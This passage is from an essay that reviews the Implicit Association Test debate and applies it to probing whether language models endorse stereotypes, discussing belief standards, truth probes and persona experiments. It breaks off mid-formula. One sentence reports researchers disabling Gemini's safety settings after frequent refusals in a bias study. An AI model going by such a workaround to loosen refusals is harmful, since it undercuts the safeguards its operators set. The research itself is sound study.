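| 6 | 20 | Candy bars and pleasant words | Apples and unpleasant words |
| 7 | 40 | Candy bars and pleasant words | Apples and unpleasant words |

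A word or picture appears, and the participant sorts it as fast as possible. After a mistake, a red X stays on the screen until the participant presses the right key. Some participants do the two pairings in the opposite order, because practice affects the result. Someone who associates pleasant things more with apples than with candy bars should be faster in blocks 3 and 4 than in 6 and 7.

Olson and Fazio, in *Reducing the Influence of Extrapersonal Associations on the Implicit Association Test* (2004), describe the scoring rule that Greenwald, Nosek and Banaji had proposed the year before. The researcher discards responses slower than ten seconds and leaves out anyone who responded in under 300 milliseconds on more than a tenth of trials. Each wrong answer gets the average time for its block plus a penalty of 600 milliseconds. The score is then

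D = ½ × [(M₆ − M₃) / s₃₆ + (M₇ − M₄) / s₄₇]

where M is the average time in a block and s is the standard deviation of the times in the two blocks being compared. Suppose that someone averages 820 milliseconds in block 3 and 900 in block 6, then 740 in block 4 and 800 in block 7, and that both standard deviations are 200. The two parts are 80/200 = 0.4 and 60/200 = 0.3, so D is 0.35, a moderate lean towards apples. Dividing by the standard deviation keeps a person whose times are very scattered from getting a large score for that reason alone.

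The score doesn't show why the participant leans toward apples. They may like apples better, or they may like candy bars better but have heard all their life that an apple a day keeps the doctor away.

### Information that is in memory but not in the attitude

Karpinski and Hilton (2001) argued that the IAT measures this second kind of association. As Olson and Fazio recount, participants took an IAT comparing apples with candy bars and also reported how much they liked each. Their IAT scores were unrelated to these reports and favoured apples more strongly. When participants were offered an apple or a candy bar at the end of the experiment, their reports predicted which one they took, but their IAT scores did not. Few people have much reason to hide a taste for chocolate, as they might for racial prejudice, so Karpinski and Hilton concluded that the test reflected "environmental associations",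 which people share with their culture without necessarily accepting them.

Olson and Fazio proposed a slightly different distinction. They define an attitude as the association in memory between a thing and one's overall evaluation of it. **Extrapersonal associations** are information that is also in memory but doesn't contribute to that evaluation. Their example is someone with a severe peanut allergy who grew up in a country where peanuts are popular. This person may feel sick at the sight of a peanut and still remember that George Washington Carver found hundreds of uses for the plant. Seeing a bowl of peanuts would not call up this fact, but being told to sort peanuts and pleasant words with the same key might, because remembering it would make the task easier.

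Olson and Fazio distinguish what a person feels from extrapersonal associations, which the person merely knows. The distinction doesn't depend on whether the person approves of the feeling. Someone might feel uneasy around a group, disapprove of the feeling and try to correct for it. Olson and Fazio would still count the unease as that person's attitude, because it is the person's own evaluation.

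### The personalized test

If the standard instructions invite people to use whatever information helps, different instructions might discourage them from doing so. Olson and Fazio changed the labels "Pleasant" and "Unpleasant" to "I like" and "I don't like", and removed the red X, which implies that there is a correct answer for everyone. In two of their four experiments, they also replaced words that everyone likes or dislikes, such as "freedom" and "murder", with things that people disagree about, such as coffee and football.

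| Experiment | Topic | People | Average score in milliseconds, standard / personalized | Correlation with questionnaires, standard / personalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Black and White names | 73 | 163 / 132 | not measured |
| 2 | Black and White names | 109 | 209 / 167 | not measured |
| 3 | Apples and candy bars | 59 | 55 / −3 | 0.09 / 0.69 |
| 4 | George W. Bush and Al Gore | 47 | 27 / 19 | 0.45 / 0.81 |

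The scores are simple differences in response time. In the first two experiments, with students who were not Black, a higher score means a stronger preference for White names. The personalized test lowered the score by about a fifth in both. Olson and Fazio explain the drop by saying that the standard labels let participants draw on the negative portrayal of Black people in American society. The two versions used the same words in the second experiment, so the difference there must have come from the labels and the missing X. But most of the preference remained, and the difference in the second experiment was no longer significant with a variant of the newer scoring rule.

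In the last two experiments, the personalized test correlated much better than the standard test did with what people said they liked, how often they said they ate each food, and which political party they favoured. Olson and Fazio use this to answer the objection that the words "I like" simply prompted people to make their later answers consistent with the test, since a wish to be consistent would hardly change which party someone favoured.

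These experiments were small. Only 26 people took the standard test in the third one, and a correlation of 0.09 in a sample that size is compatible with a true value from about −0.31 to 0.46. When Nosek and Hansen gave a standard test on the same two foods to 371 people, its scores correlated at 0.37 with what people said they liked. Much of the apparent improvement in the third experiment could therefore have come from an unusually low correlation for the standard test.

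Han, Olson and Fazio (2006) tried to create extrapersonal associations in the laboratory. As Nosek and Hansen describe the experiment, participants learned that one unfamiliar object was good and another was bad. Some then watched a video in which children said they preferred the bad one. These participants called the children's answers silly, but the answers still affected their IAT scores.

Han and colleagues took this to show that the test responds to knowledge that is not part of a person's evaluation. Nosek and Hansen argue instead that hearing the children left an association in memory, even though the participants knew the children were wrong, and that this association might still influence what participants do. The two accounts make different predictions about behaviour. If the children's remarks had no effect on how participants later treated the objects, Han and colleagues would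 be right to call the association extrapersonal.

### Asking about oneself and about the culture

Nosek and Hansen asked people how warmly they felt towards a group, food or politician and, in nearly the same words, how warmly society or the average person felt. If the IAT measures knowledge of the culture, its scores should at least partly follow the answers about other people. They ran seven studies covering 99 topics, with a total N of 107,709. Most participants were volunteers on a research website who could come back for further topics.

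In the largest study, with about 100,000 sessions on 95 topics, IAT scores had a median correlation of 0.36 with people's own attitudes and 0.04 with what they thought about the culture. Two of the smaller studies looked at racial attitudes, which many critics had treated as the clearest case of cultural contamination, and found correlations of 0.00 and −0.09 between IAT scores and cultural knowledge.

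For some topics there was a relation with cultural knowledge, but it mostly disappeared once Nosek and Hansen took people's own attitudes into account. Their study of John Kerry and George W. Bush, with 365 people, shows how. IAT scores had a correlation of 0.63 with people's own preferences and 0.20 with the preference they attributed to others, and the two kinds of answer had a correlation of 0.34 with each other. When a regression includes both, the standardized coefficient for cultural knowledge is

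β = (0.20 − 0.63 × 0.34) / (1 − 0.34²) ≈ −0.016

which is practically zero. Bush supporters tended to think that other people liked Bush too. That alone is enough to produce the correlation of 0.20, without the IAT measuring knowledge of the culture at all.

The questions about culture did measure differences in how people saw society. People's answers about society's view of the candidates had a correlation of 0.61 with who they thought would win an election held that day. In the race study, people who saw society as more favourable to White people also expected employers to prefer White applicants. In a sample asked about feelings towards Black and White Americans, people's answers about the average person varied more than their answers about themselves.

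This method can't detect a cultural influence that affects everyone equally, because a correlation depends on differences between people. If growing up in the United States added 50 milliseconds to everybody's score, the average would be too high, but the correlations would stay the same. Olson and Fazio's first two experiments concern the average, so Nosek and Hansen's correlations don't contradict them directly. Nosek and Hansen also distinguish what people can report about their culture from what they have absorbed by living in it. They found almost no separate role for what people can report, and accept that what people have absorbed may well shape the associations the test measures.

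### Did the personalized test change the task?

Nosek and Hansen's *Personalizing the Implicit Association Test increases explicit evaluation of target concepts* offers another explanation for the higher correlations. Participants are supposed to sort a picture of Kerry by who it shows. With keys labelled "I like" and "I don't like" and no red X to correct them, some may start sorting him by whether they like him. Supporters who do this will still press the right key when Kerry shares it with "I like", but they will make mistakes when he shares one with "I don't like". Taken this way, the test is partly a timed questionnaire, so it would agree better with other questionnaires.

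The mistakes fit this account. Across 58 topics and about 12,000 sessions, error rates for items such as Kerry's picture differed between the two pairings by 6.5 percentage points on the standard test and 10.7 on the personalized one. The gap was larger on the personalized test for every topic. Three further studies included a version that removed the red X but kept the standard labels. The gap was 6.6 points on the standard test, 10.6 without the X, and 13.2 with the X removed and the labels changed. The seven studies had a combined N of 15,667.

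The extra mistakes also seemed to account for the higher correlation. With the 600-millisecond penalty for errors, personalizing the test raised its correlation with people's reported attitudes from 0.37 to 0.41. Without the penalty, the correlation did not increase (0.38 and 0.37). Personalizing the test did not detectably change its correlation with cultural knowledge, which was already close to zero.

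This is good evidence that the new labels change what some people do, but it doesn't fully explain the 2004 results. Olson and Fazio left the error penalty out of their scores, so it can't have produced their higher correlations. In their experiment on Bush and Gore, participants sorted the candidates correctly 97 per cent of the time on the standard test and 95 per cent on the personalized one, not a significant difference. People who evaluate the pictures instead of sorting them might also respond at different speeds, which could still have affected the scores. But the much larger study found no increase without the penalty, so the large increases in 2004 were probably due at least partly to small samples.

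### Whose association is it?

Nosek and Hansen also questioned whether it makes sense to divide associations into a person's own and other people's. They describe a committed egalitarian who catches herself assuming that a Hispanic job applicant is unqualified. She may say the thought isn't really hers, but it occurred in her mind and could affect whom she hires, wherever she picked it up. They argue that an association is someone's own because of its "presence in mind and influence on thinking, feeling and doing". A person decides that an association is "not mine" deliberately, after noticing it, and nothing in the association itself marks whose it is.

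Olson and Fazio agree that no sharp line separates a person from their culture, and that most attitudes come from other people in some way. They claim only that some of what a person has learned about a thing doesn't affect how they evaluate it. For example, the allergic person's memory of a mascot in a top hat doesn't make them want to eat peanuts.

Having a stereotype in mind can't be enough to make it a person's own view, because a historian of prejudice can know many stereotypes without endorsing them. Nosek and Hansen come close to conceding this. They allow that some associations might affect a test but nothing else the person does, and say that it might then be wrong to call these attitudes. Both sides therefore care about whether an association affects judgments and actions outside the test.

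A stereotype may influence a person's judgment even if the person rejects it. Devine's low-prejudice students rated Donald as more hostile after being shown words they didn't notice, but nothing suggests that they would have accepted the stereotype if she had asked them about it. A person may also know a stereotype without being influenced by it.

### What carries over to language models

The most useful idea to borrow is the pair of matching questions. A researcher could give a model the ambiguous supermarket story and ask who was uncomfortable with the phone, then ask in nearly the same words who most people would say it was. With enough stereotypes, a regression could show whether a probe's scores follow the model's own answers or its answers about other people. The Kerry and Bush study shows why the regression has to include both kinds of answer. If a model tends to name the same man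 in answer to both questions, a probe that follows only one kind of answer will seem to follow the other too.

Nosek and Hansen compared thousands of people, but a single model is more like one participant who answers questions on many topics. Comparing its answers across stereotypes can show whether the probe gives higher scores to the ones the model accepts. But the probe might give higher scores to widely repeated stereotypes, and the model might also accept those most often, so the researcher would need to account for how common each one is in text. Comparing many models on one stereotype would be closer to what Nosek and Hansen did.

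Researchers can also adapt Karpinski and Hilton's offer of an apple or a candy bar to language models. After measuring a stereotype in a model's activations, they can give the model a task in which the stereotype might matter, such as deciding which customers get the beginner's instructions, and see whether the measurement predicts the model's choices.

The problem with the personalized IAT could also arise with prompts. Adding "in your own opinion" to a question, to try to make a probe measure the model's own view, might lead the model to start working out its answer earlier. The probe would then pick up the coming answer instead of a stored attitude, so higher agreement between the probe and the answer would be weak evidence about attitudes, just as a higher correlation with questionnaires was for the IAT.

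Other parts of the psychologists' approach don't transfer to language models. A transformer passes every token through the same number of layers, so an awkward pairing of categories doesn't slow it down as it does a person. More seriously, a model has no settled self to report on, whereas psychologists could usually treat people's own reports about apples or politicians as a reasonable guide to what they liked. A model's answers may change depending on whether it responds as a helpful assistant or as a bigoted character. Training can also teach it to reject stereotypes whenever someone asks about them directly.

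Researchers can manipulate a model's internal state more directly than a person's. Olson and Fazio wrote that separating personal from extrapersonal associations would require manipulating both experimentally. In people, researchers have to use indirect methods, like flashing words on a screen or showing a video of children, and can't check exactly what changed in the participant's head. In a model, they can alter the activations at a chosen layer, repeat the question with everything else held fixed, and see whether the model still names the grandfather. If it stops naming him, that would be evidence that those activations had been influencing its answer. As with Devine's students, whether the model also endorsed the stereotype would depend on what else endorsement requires.

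## What would count as a language model endorsing a stereotype?

If altering some activations stops a model from naming the grandfather, those activations were influencing its answer. They might have encoded the claim that old people can't use phones, the claim that most people would guess the grandfather, or only an association between certain words. To decide which of these counts as endorsement, we need an account of what it takes for a system to accept a claim. Several philosophers have recently proposed such accounts for language models.

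### A claim and an attitude to it

*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) distinguishes concepts, propositions and propositional attitudes. *Old* and *phone* are concepts. A proposition combines concepts into something that can be true or false, such as *old people are bad with phones*. A propositional attitude is a stance towards a proposition, such as believing it, wanting it to be true or supposing it for the sake of argument.

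Finding which concepts are active in a system doesn't show which proposition it represents. Chalmers notes that the concepts *kill* and *humans* are active both in a system that represents "Kill humans" and in one that represents "Don't kill humans". Finding the proposition doesn't show the system's attitude toward it either. His example, a negative judgment of a demographic group, is *Australians are unsuccessful*. A system might believe this, assign it a probability, have it as a goal, or suppose it to see what would follow. Similarly, a system might believe that lenders often refuse loans to members of some group, or it might have the goal of refusing them loans. A program that audits banks for discrimination would need that belief, while a lending program with that goal would itself discriminate.

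A stereotype is especially easy to confuse with the claim that many people believe it, because the two share most of their concepts, as in *old people are bad with phones* and *many people think that old people are bad with phones*.

Chalmers sees probing as a partial way to find attitudes. Ordinary probes detect concepts, but some detect whole propositions. In his example, a network was trained on the board game Othello, and a probe could detect from its activations whether a given square held a black tile. When researchers changed the activations so that the probe would detect a white tile instead, the network chose moves that fit the changed board. He takes this as stronger evidence than the probe's accuracy alone, because correlations are easy to find.

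He also describes two limits of the method. To train a probe on propositions, a researcher has to know which ones are true, which is easy for a game board and much harder for the world at large. Probing can also apply to attitudes that resemble belief, but it is not obvious how to extend it to goals or probabilities. Both limits arise because a probe measures what a state correlates with, while an attitude also depends on what effects the state has. A model that believes Australians are unsuccessful and one that is only supposing it could have very similar activations when they read a sentence saying so, but they would draw different conclusions about the next Australian they read about.

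### Standards for a belief inside a model

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four standards for judging whether an internal representation deserves to be called a belief. Such a representation would be something like a tag that marks sentences as true or false, and that the model uses when working out what to write. A representation can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

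Accuracy means that the tag mostly matches the facts on questions where the model should know the answer. The supermarket stereotype can't be used to check this, because nobody has settled how many old people must struggle with phones before "old people are bad with phones" counts as true. A researcher would have to identify the tag using settled facts, such as the capital of France, and then see how it marks the stereotype. But most people also believe the settled facts. Herrmann and Levinstein warn that a property such as being "true and believed by most Westerners" can coincide with truth on any usable set of test sentences. A tag for what most people believe would give the right answer about Paris, but it would also mark a popular stereotype as true even if the model rejected it.

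Coherence means that the tag treats rewordings alike and gives a sentence and its negation opposite marks. If it marked both "the grandfather struggled with the phone" and "the grandfather did not struggle with the phone" as true, it would be hard to say what the model believed. Some probes have failed this standard. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein took a method that had been over 80 per cent accurate on common facts and added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", and its accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 per cent.

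They argue that coherence can't rule out a tag for majority opinion, because majority opinion can be coherent too. This is true where nearly everyone agrees, but less so for disputed claims. Suppose 45 per cent of people believe a stereotype, 30 per cent reject it and 25 per cent have no view. Neither the stereotype nor its negation has majority support, so a tag for majority opinion should mark both as false, which a tag for truth should never do. Stereotypes that divide people would therefore make better test cases than ones that nearly everyone accepts.

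Uniformity means that the same tag, read in the same way, works for different subjects. This matters for stereotypes because the researcher has to find the tag using statements about geography or arithmetic and then apply it to claims about people. Herrmann and Levinstein report weak evidence against uniformity. In a 2023 experiment by Marks and Tegmark, the direction that separated true from false statements seemed to differ even between affirmative and negated statements about cities.

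The last standard, use, means that the tag helps determine what the model writes. In one of their examples, a model recommends an umbrella when asked what to take out in the rain. A researcher then pushes the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity. If the model now recommends a newspaper, it was probably using the tag. For the cab story, a researcher could push "old people are bad with phones" towards falsity and see whether the model stops naming the grandfather.

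It is harder to test whether a model uses a belief than whether it uses a grammatical feature. Changing the model's representation of "people" from plural to singular should make "is" more likely as the next word, whatever the model is writing about. But the effect of a belief depends on the model's task. The belief that old people struggle with phones might lead a helpful assistant to write simpler instructions, and a model playing a fraudster to choose an older victim.

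### When a probe has found a representation

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, asks what it means for part of a model to represent a property of its input. In one of her made-up examples, which resembles the cab story, a model reads "The doctor told the patient she was unwell" and answers that the patient was unwell. When "he" replaces "she", it answers that the doctor was unwell. A natural explanation is that the model represents the doctor as male. Harding gives three criteria for testing such explanations: information, use and misrepresentation.

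The information criterion is close to what it means for a property to be decodable. If Z is the property and h the activations, the information they share is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains once the activations are known. A successful probe guarantees that the shared information is above some minimum.

To test whether the model uses this information, a researcher reduces it, leaves the activations otherwise unchanged, and checks whether the model does its task worse. Suppose a probe gives a probability of 0.9 that the grandfather was the uncomfortable one, an uncertainty of 0.47 bits. If an intervention moved the probability to 0.5, the uncertainty would rise to 1 bit, the maximum for two options. Harding requires the uncertainty to rise for every successful probe that could plausibly stand in for the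 later layers, because nobody knows exactly how those layers extract the information.

It is difficult to leave everything else unchanged, because the same activations carry information about many properties. An intervention meant to remove the link between age and phones might also remove the information about which man is the grandfather. The model would then stop naming him, but that would be weak evidence about whether it had relied on a stereotype.

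Either a rise or a drop in accuracy after a stereotyped link is removed can be a sign that the model used it. If the model relies on the link, removing it should make the model more accurate on the ambiguous story, where the right answer is "cannot answer", and on the version in which the grandson struggles. It might make the model less accurate on stories in which the grandfather struggles, because the stereotype helped there.

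Misrepresentation means that the activations can be wrong about the input. If the story shows the grandson struggling but the activations mark the grandfather as the one in difficulty, they misrepresent the story, and the later layers may then produce the wrong name. A mere correlation between "old" and "phone" is neither right nor wrong about the story.

Harding's criteria could show that a model represents a particular grandfather as uncomfortable with a phone, without showing whether it accepts a general claim about old people. Herrmann and Levinstein's standards apply to the general claim. Endorsement covers both representing an individual in this way and accepting the general claim.

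*Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) also requires robustness. On this account, a state represents something if the system can use the information the state carries about it, and doing so enables relevant behaviour that small changes in the surroundings don't disrupt. A street map of Toronto also carries information about the ink available where it was printed, but it doesn't represent the ink for someone who only uses the map to find their way. If a model names the grandfather only when he is the first option in the list, its behaviour isn't robust.

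### Four conditions for endorsement

These accounts can be combined into a working definition. A model endorses a stereotype to the extent that:

1. it represents the claim about the group itself, and not only that people believe it;
2. this representation affects the model's own judgments, meaning answers it gives when nobody has asked for someone else's view;
3. it does so across different tasks and wordings;
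4. the model treats a person's membership of the group as evidence that the person has the trait.

The requirement about content comes from Chalmers's point that similar concepts can form different propositions. The requirement about the model's own judgments adapts the criterion of use, and the one about tasks and wordings draws on coherence, uniformity and robustness. The requirement about judging individuals from their group comes from how people use stereotypes. None of these accounts includes it, because they deal with attitudes, belief or representation in general. Herrmann and Levinstein describe a relevant example, a model that interviews job candidates and relies on race or gender in a problematic way while giving quite different reasons for its recommendations.

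A model with an accurate base rate does not necessarily meet all four conditions, even though it represents something about old people themselves and may reasonably treat a man's age as evidence. "A third of people over seventy have trouble booking a cab with an app" is a different claim from "old people can't cope with phones", and it justifies giving less weight to a person's age. In the invented figures used earlier, the odds that the grandfather rather than the grandson was uncomfortable were 0.54 to 0.04, or 13.5 to 1. Suppose the story then describes the grandson struggling with the app, and that this description is 1,000 times more likely if he was the uncomfortable one. The odds are now 13.5 to 1,000, so the probability that it was the grandfather is only 1.3 per cent. A model that had read the story correctly would still favour the grandfather only if it started from odds of more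 than 1,000 to 1, which no realistic base rate would justify.

The conditions call for different kinds of evidence:

| Condition | What a probe can contribute | What behaviour or intervention can contribute |
|---|---|---|
| The claim itself | Whether activations distinguish the claim from a report that people believe it | Whether the model answers differently when asked if the claim is true and if people believe it |
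| Own judgments | Where to intervene | Whether changing the activations changes the model's answer |
| Tasks and wordings | Whether one probe works across subjects and rewordings | Whether the same tendency appears in stories, advice and estimates |
| Evidence about individuals | Whether activations mark the grandfather as the one who struggled | Whether the answer changes with the person's group, and how much contrary evidence reverses it |

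A probe is most useful for testing the condition about content, because carefully contrasted sentences might separate the claim that a stereotype is true from the report that people believe it. Even a perfectly accurate probe can't show that the condition about the model's own judgments is met.

A model can also meet only some of the conditions. For example, a model that accepts the general claim about old people but responds "cannot answer" whenever a story is ambiguous endorses the stereotype in part. Reporting which conditions a model meets is more useful than giving a single verdict.

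### Can a model endorse anything?

The four conditions for endorsement can be applied to a model without assuming that it has a mind, since they concern only what the model represents and how this affects its output. Some people would object that a program can't endorse a stereotype because it has no beliefs, and may lack consciousness, understanding or whatever else a mind requires. Chalmers avoids this dispute by defining generalized propositional attitudes, which don't require a mind. He says that even a thermostat plausibly represents that the temperature is 60 degrees and has 70 degrees as its goal.

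Some theories of belief in people don't require consciousness either. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) quote the philosopher Stalnaker, who holds that to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if it were true. They argue that on such theories, language agents, which are programs that combine a language model with a written memory, goals and plans, have beliefs. A model that answers a single question about a cab has no such memory, so their argument doesn't directly apply to it. However, *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) finds no special barrier to language models representing the world if representing something only means carrying information about it.

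Another version of the objection is that a language model only predicts the next word, so it doesn't track what is true. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses the goal of training with the means of achieving it. Evolution favoured people who left descendants, yet people still track the truth about many things because it helps them survive. Similarly, tracking the truth could help a model predict text. This doesn't show that any model does so, but the training goal alone can't settle whether one does.

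A thermostat would fail the condition about content, because it can't distinguish a room being 60 degrees from people thinking that it is. This addresses the opposite worry, that generalized attitudes are too easy to have. A model could still meet all four conditions without being responsible for its attitudes in the way a prejudiced person might be.

### Endorsement in patches

Endorsement may be fragmentary even in people. In *Implicit attitudes and moral responsibility*, the philosopher Neil Levy argues that implicit attitudes, which the IAT is meant to measure, are more than associations because they take part in something like inference, but that they are not beliefs either. For example, people will pay extra for clothes that a celebrity they like has worn, but less if someone has washed the clothes since. Adding up associations would not explain the lower price, because most people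 have good associations with clean laundry.

But these inferences fail in ways that inferences from a belief would not. In one set of experiments, a label reading "not poison" bothered people as though it read "poison". Levy calls states like this "patchy endorsements" because they take part in only some of the inferences a belief would and respond to only some kinds of evidence. By "endorsement" he means that the state represents something as true, whether or not the person approves of it.

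A language model could be patchy in a similar way. Two models might answer questions on ten kinds of task, with the same number of questions for each kind. One might favour the stereotype in 60 per cent of the questions of every kind, and the other in every question of six kinds and none of the other four. Both average 60 per cent, so a developer who saw only the average would not know which uses of the second model to worry about.

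A model's statements about a stereotype probably won't always match its behavior. People show a similar mismatch. *Biased by our imaginings* cites a meta-analysis that found a correlation of only 0.24 between people's scores on the Implicit Association Test (IAT) and their explicit attitudes. If implicit biases are unconscious beliefs, an egalitarian with such a bias would both believe and not believe that women are weak, which sounds incoherent. Treating endorsement as a matter of degree avoids this problem. A model that denies the stereotype when asked but relies on it in stories only partly meets the condition about tasks and wordings.

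Levy thinks the gaps in implicit attitudes are large enough to make them a different kind of state from belief. Stammers (2017) disagrees in *A Patchier Picture Still*, arguing that some ordinary beliefs respond to evidence less well than some implicit attitudes do. In one experiment she describes, participants read either a strong or a weak argument for hiring an African American professor. Both arguments mentioned African American professors equally often, but participants who read the strong one showed less bias on a later IAT. In another, reading one sentence about which of two fictional tribes was peaceful and which was savage affected people's implicit attitudes as strongly as 240 trials that paired the tribes with those ideas.

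Stammers concludes that beliefs and implicit attitudes overlap on a continuum. This view seems to fit language models better, since Herrmann and Levinstein's standards also come in degrees. Chalmers similarly takes a consistent wrong answer to suggest that a model has a false belief, and an answer that changes with the wording of the prompt to suggest that it has no stable belief. Patchiness therefore limits how far a researcher can generalize from one test, but it doesn't make the idea of endorsement useless.

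### Knowledge that affects a judgment

Nosek and Hansen hold that an association is a person's own if it influences what they think and do. This suggests another objection. If a model's knowledge of a stereotype affects its judgments, perhaps the model already has the attitude, and there is no distinction between knowing the stereotype and endorsing it.

However, knowledge of what other people believe should affect some of a model's judgments. Suppose a seventy-year-old network engineer asks for help with a job application. A model might advise her to put her recent certificates at the top, because employers may assume that someone her age is bad with technology. The stereotype affects this advice only as a fact about what employers may think. On Stalnaker's account of belief, we would expect a system that believed employers held the stereotype to give this advice, even if it thought they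 were wrong.

If the model had advised her to look for less technical work, the advice might have been based on an assumption that the stereotype was true of her, or on a prediction that employers would turn her down. To help distinguish these explanations, the engineer could add to the prompt that this employer is known for hiring older engineers. That should change the advice if it was based on expected prejudice, but it gives no reason to change the advice if the model endorses the stereotype, because it adds no information about what older people can do.

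The objection is stronger when an association affects the answer without the model representing any claim. The words "grandfather" and "phone" might together make "the grandfather" a more likely answer, whatever the rest of the story says. Madva (2015), in *Why implicit attitudes are (probably) not beliefs*, argues that a state is a belief only if it is sensitive to logical form, including words such as "not" and "if". If the story added that the grandfather was *not* the one who had trouble, and the model became more likely to name him because the sentence mentioned him again, an association would explain this better than a belief would.

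Such a model would not endorse the stereotype under the definition above, because it would fail the condition about content. It could still send the engineer the beginner's instructions, so finding that a model doesn't endorse a stereotype doesn't show that it treats people fairly.

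## Can a probe tell what people believe from what the model accepts?

A probe might give "old people are bad with phones" a high score because many people believe it or because the model accepts it. To find out which, a researcher needs inputs for which the two explanations predict different scores, such as a claim that most people believe but the model rejects.

### Asking for society's view

The easiest approach is to ask directly. In *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities*, Ostrow and Lopez (2025) asked 97 people, and three chat models widely used in August 2024, how society views seven groups, including women, gay men and nonbinary people. For some questions, they rated how warm or competent society considers a group on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers also told the models "I am not interested in your personal beliefs", much as Devine had told her students.

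GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 placed the groups much as people did. Women scored highest on warmth and men on competence, with bisexual people, gay men and lesbians close together in the middle. Gemini 1.5 produced a different pattern. The models' averages fell between 3 and 4 and people's between 2 and 4, so the models' picture of society was kinder. Training to avoid negative remarks about groups might explain this. In pilot tests Gemini refused about a third of the prompts, and Ostrow and Lopez turned off the models' safety settings to get answers.

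A model can also be wrong about society. *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models* describes an experiment in which people and two models interpreted abstract art and inkblots, then predicted how members of various social groups would interpret them. People moderately exaggerated the groups' real tendencies. The models' predictions bore little relation to the groups' actual answers, even after further training on the participants' responses.

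To compare society's view with the model's own, a researcher can put both to the model as claims and measure how strongly it affirms each. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) uses a suitable score. The prompt asks whether a statement is correct (A) or incorrect (B), and the score is

p_A / (p_A + p_B)

where p_A and p_B are the probabilities that the model answers with each letter. With invented numbers, a model might score 0.9 on "Most people think that old people are bad with phones" and 0.2 on "Old people are bad with phones".

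A model that only knows the stereotype should answer like this. But a developer can also train a model to deny sweeping claims about groups without changing what it assumes about the grandfather in the cab story. Suppose that 99 per cent of models that only know the stereotype would deny it when asked, and so would 90 per cent of those that rely on it elsewhere. If a researcher starts from a 30 per cent chance of endorsement, a denial lowers it to

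(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.99) ≈ 0.28

so the difference between the two answers is only weak evidence.

A model's answers about what people believe and what is true may also affect each other. In *Belief in the Machine*, Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) gave fifteen models questions of the form "I believe that p. Do I believe that p?", where the right answer is always yes. When p was false, the models were right only 54.4 per cent of the time, compared with 80.7 per cent when the belief was James's or Mary's. When a user told GPT-4o that he believed cracking his knuckles would give him arthritis, it replied that it could not determine whether he believed it. Newer models may not make this mistake, but a model that does could understate how many people hold a stereotype because it treats the stereotype as false.

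### A barista who did not see the milk change

Belief is easier to separate from truth in a story, because the writer decides what is true and what each character knows. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) uses stories like one in which a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in only one of the story's two versions. Each version ends with a statement about what is in the pitcher.

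| Noor sees the swap | Statement | Noor believes it | True in the story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | The pitcher contains almond milk | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | The pitcher contains oat milk | No | No |
| No | The pitcher contains almond milk | No | Yes |
| No | The pitcher contains oat milk | Yes | No |

The researchers needed the version in which Noor doesn't see the swap, because her belief then differs from the truth. If they had used only the version in which she sees it, a probe for her belief would have been the same as a probe for the truth.

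Zhu and colleagues studied Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small chat model. Attention in each layer consists of several units called heads, and they trained separate probes for each head. Probes on many heads could identify the true state of affairs. On most heads, probes did no better than chance at identifying the character's belief, but on a group of heads in the middle layers they reached over 80 per cent accuracy. Probes on some heads could distinguish all four combinations of the true state and the character's belief.

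On questions about what a character believes, the model was right 95 per cent of the time when the character knew about the change and 33 per cent when the character didn't. Zhu and colleagues then pushed the activations along the direction for false statements that the character believes. Accuracy rose to 66 per cent when the character didn't know about the change, but fell to 85 per cent when the character did. Pushing along a random direction left accuracy at 33 per cent when the character didn't know.

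The model could therefore represent what a character believes separately from what is true in the story. Zhu and colleagues describe the probe's reading of what is true as the model's own belief, but the story states that the coworker swapped the milk, and a model can represent this as part of the story without accepting anything about the world. A story can't establish whether old people are bad with phones, so to study a stereotype, a researcher needs a probe for truth in general.

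### Probes for true and false statements

A truth probe learns to separate true statements, such as "Paris is the capital city of France", from false ones, such as "Paris is the capital city of Germany". *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes one that classified 94 per cent of test statements correctly using activations from the twelfth layer of Llama-3-8B.

Herrmann and Levinstein's warning applies here, because a probe for popular opinion would do just as well on such statements. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that a model's beliefs are difficult to separate from commonly held ones. The best test would use false statements that some identifiable people believe.

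### False claims that Darwin would have believed

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) uses false claims that people in the past would probably have believed. Charles Darwin, for example, would have accepted that a substance called the luminiferous aether transmits light waves, a claim physicists now reject. For each of fifteen historical characters, the researchers had another language model write 120 false claims that the character would probably have believed and 120 on similar topics that the character would have rejected. Because all the claims are false, a difference in how a model treats the two sets can't be due to their truth or falsity.

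Ten of the characters were real people, including Marie Curie, Thucydides and Richard Nixon. The other five were types, such as a Victorian spiritualist and a radio engineer of the 1930s. The main model was Llama 3.3 70B, with some experiments repeated on the smaller Qwen 3 8B. Sturgeon and colleagues gave these models a persona, meaning a character in whose voice to answer, in four ways:

- A **system prompt**, an instruction placed before the conversation, described the character's identity, era, style and limits of knowledge.
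- **In-context examples** gave up to 32 questions and first-person answers about the character's life, without naming the character.
- **Fine-tuning**, or further training on a small set of examples, used 300 answers in the character's voice.
- **Open Character Training** taught the model to prefer answers in character over its usual ones, then trained it on descriptions of itself written as the character.

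When asked about details such as its name and birthplace, Llama answered in character as the persona every time with the system prompt and 98.4 per cent of the time after fine-tuning. With in-context examples, it did so only about half the time, even when given all 32.

### The truth scale and the two tests of behaviour

The truth probe learned from 800 true and 800 false statements that had nothing to do with the characters. Its raw scores vary with the model and the format of the text, so Sturgeon and colleagues converted them to a common scale:

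z = (s − m_F) / (m_T − m_F)

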